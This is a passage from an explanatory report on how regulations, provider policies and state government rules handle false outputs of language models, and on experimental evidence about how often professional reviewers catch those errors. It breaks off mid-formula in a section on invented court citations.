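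The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk court software, including tools that draft a judge's reasoning and tools that read the facts of a case and suggest how precedents apply. Transcription of hearings falls outside this category, even though the Commission accepts that inaccurate transcripts may affect people's rights. A chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and remedies is also outside it, although someone could lose the right to appeal if the chatbot invents a deadline. The classification depends on how close a tool is to the official decision, which is a poor guide to how much damage a false statement can do.

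Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong), and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If the organisation has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

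Neither article requires anyone to check every output, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Article 15 addresses false outputs more directly by requiring "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it sets no figure. The organisation still has to judge how many outputs to check and how closely.

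The duty concerning automation bias may be especially hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address two other causes, a system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, an organisation could warn its reviewers about automation bias but allow them only ten seconds per case.

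None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that companies lacked technical standards for showing compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the high-risk standards in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

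If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, the duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. Organisations must also support "AI literacy" among their staff, but the July amendment weakened this duty by adding that they needn't guarantee any particular person's level of knowledge. National authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office can impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies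 that don't comply.

### Clinical software for professionals and for patients

In the United States, the rules for medical software depend heavily on who reads its output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide what to do. The FDA issued new guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

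A program must meet four conditions to be exempt:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't primarily rely on the software.

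The last three conditions appear in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*. A program that reads a patient's record and recommends a drug to a doctor could qualify if it also shows the test results and guideline passages behind the recommendation. Showing only the drug's name would fail the fourth condition.

A program that makes the same recommendation to the patient fails the third condition, even if it explains the recommendation well. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulatory compliance, describes software for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". Software classed as a device is still allowed, but it must meet the FDA's requirements for devices, which for riskier products include a review before sale.

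This resembles the middle tier in the previous section, where a qualified person had to judge the output. But the exemption concerns what the software allows a doctor to do, so the software's legal status doesn't change if the doctor never opens the guideline. The fourth condition doesn't set an error rate, and it addresses false outputs only indirectly, by giving doctors the means to notice them. That works less well if the explanation is itself a hallucination, such as a real guideline cited for something it doesn't recommend.

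The guidance is not binding, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes, but the statute behind it is. The guidance explains how the FDA interprets the four conditions and where the agency intends not to enforce the device rules. If a company sells a device without meeting the requirements, the FDA can send a warning letter or ask a court to stop the sales.

General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly. Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, but millions of people ask chatbots about their symptoms regardless. In January 2026, OpenAI opened a health section of ChatGPT and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps a company argue that its product isn't a device, but patients can still act on a false answer.

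### Therapy and court filings

Some US states have stricter rules for AI in mental health care. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or offer it to the public, including through AI. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some support tasks such as preparing notes. But they may not use it for any form of therapeutic communication with clients, or let it produce treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the law, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

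Nevada's law of the same year bars companies from representing an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. It also limits therapists to using AI for administrative support and requires them to review its output.

These laws address hallucination only indirectly. Illinois forbids a chatbot from conducting therapy whether or not its replies are accurate, because the law depends on who is licensed to treat people. The law doesn't penalise a person who confides in a chatbot, and it exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. The hard cases are general assistants that people use as therapists even though their makers don't advertise therapy.

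In US federal civil cases, the person who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that, as far as they can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", the legal arguments have a basis in law and the factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. The rule predates chatbots by decades and applies to a claim whatever its origin, so a lawyer can't blame an invented case on the software. It also covers people who represent themselves. Judges can order signers who break the rule to pay a penalty.

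Some courts have added rules that mention AI. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas amended its rules in December 2023 to warn lawyers that AI tools may produce "factually or legally inaccurate content" and to require that they "review and verify any computer-generated content". The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule, which would have required lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-generated text, but decided in 2024 not to adopt it. Rule 11 already makes the signer responsible for a filing, so the main practical effect of an AI-specific rule is to remind people to check.

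Professional ethics rules also distinguish uses by risk to some extent. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks a model for ideas needs to check less than one who asks it for authorities to cite. The opinion is not binding, and state disciplinary bodies enforce their own versions of the underlying rules. Lawyers must judge how much checking is enough, and a judge or disciplinary panel may later disagree.

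### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Providers restrict use by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of 29 October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies don't define "appropriate". A doctor who reads every answer would presumably meet the condition, but it is less clear whether a doctor who only designed the questions would.

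The same policies prohibit people from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including finance, credit, employment, housing, insurance, law and medicine. Financial advice can therefore be restricted because it needs a licence or because the system makes the decision.

OpenAI's terms of use say users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case", with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. This requirement isn't tiered by risk, since it applies to a birthday as much as to a drug dose. In practice, it moves responsibility for a false output from OpenAI to the user.

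Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets extra requirements for high-risk areas, including law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. When a business uses Claude to give consumers advice in one of these areas, a qualified professional in that field "must review the content or decision prior to dissemination or finalization". The business must also disclose that it used AI, and is responsible for the accuracy of what it gives out. These requirements don't apply to a business that uses Claude only for internal work or sells to other businesses.

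| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the condition | Advice that requires a licence, or an automated high-stakes decision | Advice or decisions for consumers in a listed area |
| When the professional acts | Unspecified | Before the advice or decision is final |
| Does the policy mention accuracy? | Yes, in the terms of use, for all output | Yes, in the high-risk requirements |
| Who enforces it | OpenAI, by restricting or closing accounts | Anthropic, by restricting or closing accounts |

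Both companies can change these terms on their own, so anyone planning a product needs to check the version in force. The terms are also difficult to enforce, because a provider may be able to see that a business generated a will, but not whether a lawyer read it before the client did.

Neither policy requires a professional to review what a chatbot tells someone who asks about their own illness or lease. Anthropic's review requirement covers businesses that pass advice to consumers. When some people took OpenAI's October 2025 wording to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, OpenAI replied that it would continue to help people understand health and legal information. For people asking for themselves, the only checks are how cautiously the model responds and whether they can recognise a mistake.

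### Oregon: a person who will stand behind the output

Governments can give their own staff more precise instructions than they give the public. The State of Oregon adopted a detailed set, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy*, on 16 June 2026. The policy covers most of the executive branch, but not the Secretary of State or the State Treasurer. It applies to systems that generate content or act as agents, and prohibits staff from using unapproved AI systems for work.

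The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) defines human review by what a responsible person must confirm, which is that the facts are right, that the output suits its purpose, and that it is "something they are willing to stand behind". Before releasing the output, the reviewer should also be able to say honestly that they accept responsibility for any mistake.

The instructions for low-risk internal uses are less demanding than that definition. A reviewer has to scan the output and verify the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and citations. For repetitive work such as converting scanned pages into text, the reviewer may check only a sample. A reviewer who follows these steps can't honestly confirm that every statement is correct, but the steps are still a sensible use of limited time, provided the reviewer correctly identifies which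 facts would cause harm if wrong.

Agencies often don't need a separate record of the review, because signing a document or closing a ticket can count as approval. But a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer spent an hour on the document or a few seconds.

For Microsoft's assistant Copilot, the State of Oregon's *Copilot General Usage Procedure* (2026) recommends different levels of care according to the task and the audience. These are some of its recommendations:

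| Task | For personal use | Within the agency | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Routine | Documented review | Caution |
| Summarising documents or meetings | Routine | Documented review | Discouraged |
| Writing from a vague prompt | Caution | Caution | Discouraged |
| Real-time translation | Routine | Caution | Discouraged |

Even routine uses need human review. The recommendations become stricter as more people see the output and as the model supplies more of the content. A model supplies less when it proofreads text that a person wrote than when it fills the gaps left by a vague prompt. But audience size is an imperfect measure of harm. A summary that only one caseworker reads before cutting off a family's benefits could do far more damage than a clumsy public notice.

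Under the State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026), an agency seeking approval for a new use of AI reviews it and submits a form to the state's central IT office. If the office classes the use as higher-risk, it sets further requirements that the agency must complete.

The State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) covers uses that may affect people's rights or safety. The specifications were "still in development" when Oregon issued the document, but agencies will probably have to supply a list of risks and safeguards, a testing plan with pass and fail criteria, and a plan for monitoring the system and withdrawing it if it goes wrong. A change of model could trigger new tests. Agencies will probably also have to publish a plain-language account of what the system does, how they tested it and who oversees it. The document defines hallucination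 and recommends connecting models to authoritative sources to reduce it, but doesn't set a maximum error rate.

The IT office monitors AI use across the state government and can recommend that the state's chief information officer limit it. The Arkansas Office of State Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is more explicit about consequences for individuals. It provides for periodic audits, and staff who break it can lose their jobs.

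### California: a risk level set by data and use

California asks agencies to classify a system by risk before they buy or build it. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) is a form with low, moderate and high risk levels. An agency rates the damage a security failure could do, the sensitivity of the data and the intended use, and the highest rating sets the level for the whole system.

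A system is high-risk if it handles confidential or personal data, or if its output informs safety decisions, such as what load a bridge can bear. Examples of low-risk systems include tools that summarise text and tools that generate references to laws and court cases. The scale therefore doesn't measure the chance of a false output. A grammar checker that handles personal data can rank above a tool that finds case law, even though invented cases are a familiar kind of hallucination.

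The checks in the previous section depended on the risk level, but a check can also change that level. A system that supports a decision using no confidential data is low-risk if a qualified expert verifies its output against the original source, and moderate-risk otherwise. This can work if the expert really does the checking, and it gives agencies a reason to arrange expert review. But an agency that promises the review and later lets it lapse would have a system rated too low. The department reserves the right to audit systems rated low, which may catch some of these cases.

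For systems rated moderate or high risk, the agency must complete the second part of the form, which lists mandatory safeguards. The first is "human verification to ensure accuracy and factuality of the output". Another requires the state to be able to continue its services if the system fails or gives inaccurate results. The agency must also explain how it will "identify and mitigate hallucinations" and who can reject or correct the output. The form doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable or how a reviewer should look for them.

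Senior information and security officers sign the form, and the department discusses the safeguards with the agency. The completed form is confidential, so outsiders will find it harder to learn what an agency promised in California than in Oregon, which plans to publish its accounts of higher-risk systems. The department has since added simpler forms for some common office uses, announced in *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms*.

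Other governments leave more to each agency. The *DATA-04 AI Policy* (2025) from Washington State's WaTech requires agencies to identify and document their high-risk systems. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance* advises city staff to check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. The tests of cited answers in an earlier section showed that the second check catches many errors that the first misses. The guidance also warns that verification can take enough work to cancel the time saved by using AI.

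Some everyday uses fall outside these rules. California's assessment doesn't apply when staff enter no state data, and the form lists AI-generated search results as an example. Oregon's policy also excludes results from web search engines. An official in either state could look up a filing deadline, read a false AI-generated answer at the top of the results page, and pass it on to a member of the public without triggering the state's approval process.

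## Do people who review model outputs catch the errors?

Many of these rules depend on a qualified person noticing when a model's output is false. Oregon wants someone to take responsibility for the output, and Anthropic wants a professional to read advice before it reaches a consumer. In experiments, such people catch some errors but often miss between a third and two-thirds of them.

### Physicians with faulty drafts and faulty advice

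In a simulation of this kind of review, 20 primary care physicians read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. No physicians in the study wrote replies without AI, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made on their own.

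*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

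| | Unaltered advice | Three faulty recommendations | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, physicians with faulty advice still got the diagnosis right about 62% of the time in the cases with errors. They therefore resisted the faulty advice more often than they followed it, but a fall from 90% to 62% is very large for a hospital. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so some of the difference may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled.

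### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias, or accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A doctor who signs a note describing a procedure that never took place makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks an allergy because the draft left it out makes an error of omission.

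A reviewer may miss an error because of automation bias or because they don't know the right answer. To tell which, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered unaided, then saw an answer with sources from CORA, a retrieval system the researchers had built, and could change their own answers.

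In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. In 17 of these (35%), the physician gave up the correct answer. Lack of knowledge can't explain those 17, because the physician had already chosen the right answer. Similarly, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

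But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were selective about following CORA. They adopted its answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (about 64%) where they were wrong and it was right, and rejected its answer about 65% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A hospital that looked only at this average would correctly conclude that the tool helps, but would miss the patients for whom it led physicians to change a right answer to a wrong one.

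### Programmers, lawyers and the public

Programmers can run a model's output as well as read it, which ought to make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of each person's tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

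Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a single catch rate for programmers doesn't mean much. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect wasn't fixed, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants were almost as confident in the code when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

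Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. A manager judging a review should therefore ask what the reviewer did rather than how sure they are. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

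*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues that found similar overconfidence. Among its 47 participants, developers who used an AI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure.

The evidence on lawyers comes mostly from errors that reached a court. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still growing from year to year. In each filing, either nobody checked the citations or the check failed. This count doesn't show what share of fabrications lawyers catch, because it leaves out the ones they removed before filing.

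Results were more favourable in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete legal tasks with different AI tools. AI World (2026) reports that students using a retrieval-based tool produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students without AI, while a model that reasoned before answering but had no retrieval introduced new ones. The trial measured the errors left in the finished work, not how many the students noticed and removed.

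Members of the public face a harder task because they often don't know the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from more than 420 people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model was right on 69% of them, and it was wrong while the people were right on only 8.9%. So people answering on their own were right on fewer than a third of the questions the model got wrong. Telling them to check more carefully can't help much with the rest unless they look up the answers.

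### Expertise

Reviewers who know the subject catch more errors. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed more than three times as many silent defects as those who rated themselves beginners. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Radiologists show the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly.

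| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers: silent defects fixed | 17% | 39% | 57% |
| Radiologists: mammograms rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 25% | 46% |

The suggestions were simulated and didn't come from a language model, but rejecting confident wrong advice is a similar task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents, also found that more advanced training in radiology was strongly protective.

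Requiring a qualified reviewer is therefore better than accepting anybody. But the most experienced radiologists still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong, and advanced programmers missed more than 40% of defects. A licensed reviewer could recognise many errors but may still miss them in practice.

### Training in the use of AI

There is much less evidence that teaching people about AI helps. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't measure how much the course helped, if at all.

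In the programming study, people who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were no better at finding silent defects than people who rarely did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a model when they also get AI-literacy training, but the CORA results show that people can benefit more on average without catching more errors.

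Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through the programming study, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice with the tasks could explain some or all of the rise. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

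These trials haven't tested the general courses that organisations may rely on, such as those meant to satisfy the duty to support AI literacy under European Union law.

### Rarer errors

As models improve, reviewers see fewer errors and probably miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people looked for targets in batches containing different shares of them. As targets became rarer, people missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items.

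Combining more people's judgments raised that miss rate, because a majority vote makes misses more likely when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error. If three independent reviewers each have a 55% chance of missing an error, the majority misses it about 57% of the time. If any one of them can stop the output, the error gets through only when all three miss it, which happens about 17% of the time. This second rule produces more false alarms, but it is better where an error would be serious.

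The programming study contains a hint of the same effect. Besides the silent defects, each participant saw code that visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when there was one correct task in between. One correct task may therefore be enough to make people relax again. However, the 9% is unreliable because those 11 cases came from six people and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

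None of the language-model trials described so far varied only how often the model was wrong. They also used far more errors than a good current system would make on easy work. In the group that Qazi and colleagues gave faulty advice, half the cases contained it, and 22% of Biro and colleagues' drafts contained errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists were assisted by a model that reads tissue images, and they saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. If people are less watchful when errors are rare, the language-model trials overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch with a system like that.

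A better model can still reduce the number of missed errors when reviewers become less vigilant. If errors fall from 200 to 20 per 1,000 outputs while the share that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 70%, missed errors fall from 80 to 14. The danger comes when people respond by using the model far more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limiting the volume of AI output in high-stakes fields, gives the example of an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who find that an employer has to pay supervisors more to keep them vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

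### Warnings and signals of uncertainty

The simplest aid for reviewers is a notice that the model can make mistakes. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a study by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, an obsolete data-protection method that attackers can break. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame participants' reliance on the advice.

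A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives the reader no reason to check one more than another. A signal attached to a particular output can give such a reason. In the programming study, participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed and a comment described the problem, so their failure to catch silent defects wasn't due to laziness or an inability to use the tools.

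*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which tested a signal of this kind. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

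Physicians given the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, which used another model and other participants, faulty advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. If all three models make the same error, the light will show green for a false answer, and the physician may trust that answer more than they would have without the light.

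Showing several possible answers is another way of expressing uncertainty. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for questions on which the model had low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's alone. The gain was 17.4 points on tasks where the suggestions were right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Participants mostly became better at adopting correct answers, rather than at catching errors as a reviewer should.

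### Sources and explanations

Many policies ask for linked sources, and these do help people check answers. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether each of CORA's citations supported its answer. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Citations that seem to support an answer are therefore evidence that it is right, but they also made physicians more willing to believe wrong answers.

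| | Physician saw no supporting citation | Physician saw a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the supporting citations. Physicians who found a wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to read its source as agreeing, which could explain part of the pattern. Whether or not it does, citations didn't protect against the errors that looked best supported. HalluHard found many claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them, and these errors are the most likely to get past a reviewer who only glances at the reference.

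Explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
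|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. It probably did, because a radiologist can compare each step with the image. But GPT-4 also diagnosed one more case in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, so better advice may explain some of the difference between those groups.

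An explanation can also be persuasive and wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Explanations seem most useful when readers can check their steps independently.

### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Another approach is to have reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the model's. This ought to reduce automation bias, because they then have their own view to compare with it. Chanda and colleagues' study used this approach, and physicians still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer from the start, so we can't tell how many more they would have given up that way.

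A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, compared doctors who got the AI's opinion before giving their own with doctors who got it afterwards. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. It is therefore plausible but unproven that reviewers do better when they answer first. Answering first also removes most of the time saved by using a model, because the reviewer has to do the task, so it makes more sense for a few high-stakes judgements than for a thousand summaries.

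### Where review worked well

Review has worked much better on clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 discharge notes drafted by a language model and found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the drafts removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. One invented detail is far too little data to establish a catch rate, but it was the kind of error a clinician can check against the patient's record.

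This may explain why review works better for some tasks than others. A clinician checking a transcript of their own dictation knows what it should say, and the transcript doesn't include arguments for its errors. A physician diagnosing an unfamiliar case doesn't already know the right answer, and the model gives reasons to believe the one it proposes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify independently.

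Omissions are harder to find even in notes, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The discharge audit found six omissions, but 58% of the notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases left out the same item, so the omissions were probably minor. For anything important, a checklist of what the note must contain would help more than a second reading.

### What the catch rates imply for a rule that requires review

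The worked example in the section on risk tiers assumes that reviewers catch 70% of errors. If they catch fewer, the middle tier (use after review) can disappear.

Let $k$ be the share of errors that reviewers catch and $b$ the time a model saves per answer. As before, $e$ is the error rate, $c$ the cost of a review and $S$ the harm from one unnoticed error, all costs being measured in time. By Lonkar's rule, review is then worth its cost if $ekS>c$. Using reviewed answers is better than not using the model if $e(1-k)S<b-c$. Some value of $S$ satisfies both conditions only if

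$$k>\frac{c}{b}.$$

So the share of errors that reviewers catch has to be larger than the share of the saved time that reviewing takes, whatever the error rate. In the example, the model saved 5 minutes per answer and a review took 2, so reviewers had to catch more than 40% of the errors. The table uses the same times and 2% error rate, but replaces the assumed catch rate with measured ones.

| Catch rate taken from | Share caught | Harm per error at which use after review is the best choice |
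|---|---|---|
| Physicians editing drafted replies | 33% | None |
| Programmers with silent defects | 39% | None |
| Dermatology physicians keeping a right answer | 65% | 155 to 424 minutes |
| Review of speech-recognition notes | 88% | 114 to about 1,200 minutes |

For the first two rows, the organisation should use the answers without review if errors have minor consequences, and otherwise not use them at all. The times are invented and will differ for real tasks, but the comparison shows how a review requirement can take thousands of hours and leave an organisation no better off than without the model.

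Slower checking can raise $k$, but it also raises $c$. Making errors easier to find is cheaper, for instance with an automatic check that fails visibly. Even at an 88% catch rate, reviewers miss about one error in eight, so a reviewer's approval isn't enough to move a task out of "no use" if a single error could kill somebody.

An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate the way the experiments did, instead of relying on these numbers. It can plant known errors in a small share of the outputs it sends for review, count how many the reviewers correct, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. Telling reviewers which ones they missed gives them the kind of feedback that may have helped the programmers.

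## Have tiered policies reduced harm in practice?

A policy can reduce harm even if reviewers miss many errors, because it can also keep models away from the riskiest tasks and make people check work they would otherwise have trusted. To tell whether a policy has reduced harm, researchers need to compare harm with and without it, or before and after it, and account for changes in how much people use the models and how often the models are wrong.

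Little of the available evidence shows whether tiered policies have reduced harm. Court records document many failures, but not the errors that rules prevented. Medical researchers have run controlled studies of single parts of a tiered policy, such as physician approval and graded warnings, with mixed results. The strongest result comes from breast cancer screening, where the AI wasn't a language model.

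### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, most of it fake citations. It listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The table adds earlier totals from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Charlotin's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The last column is calculated from the totals.

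| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

As of October 2026, 1,492 of the cases came from the United States. Vaquill counted 885 (59%) involving people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Over those years, judges issued orders about AI and lawyers could take courses on its ethical use, but Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted.

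It is tempting to conclude that the rules failed, but the count depends on much more than the rules:

$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times e \times m \times d$$

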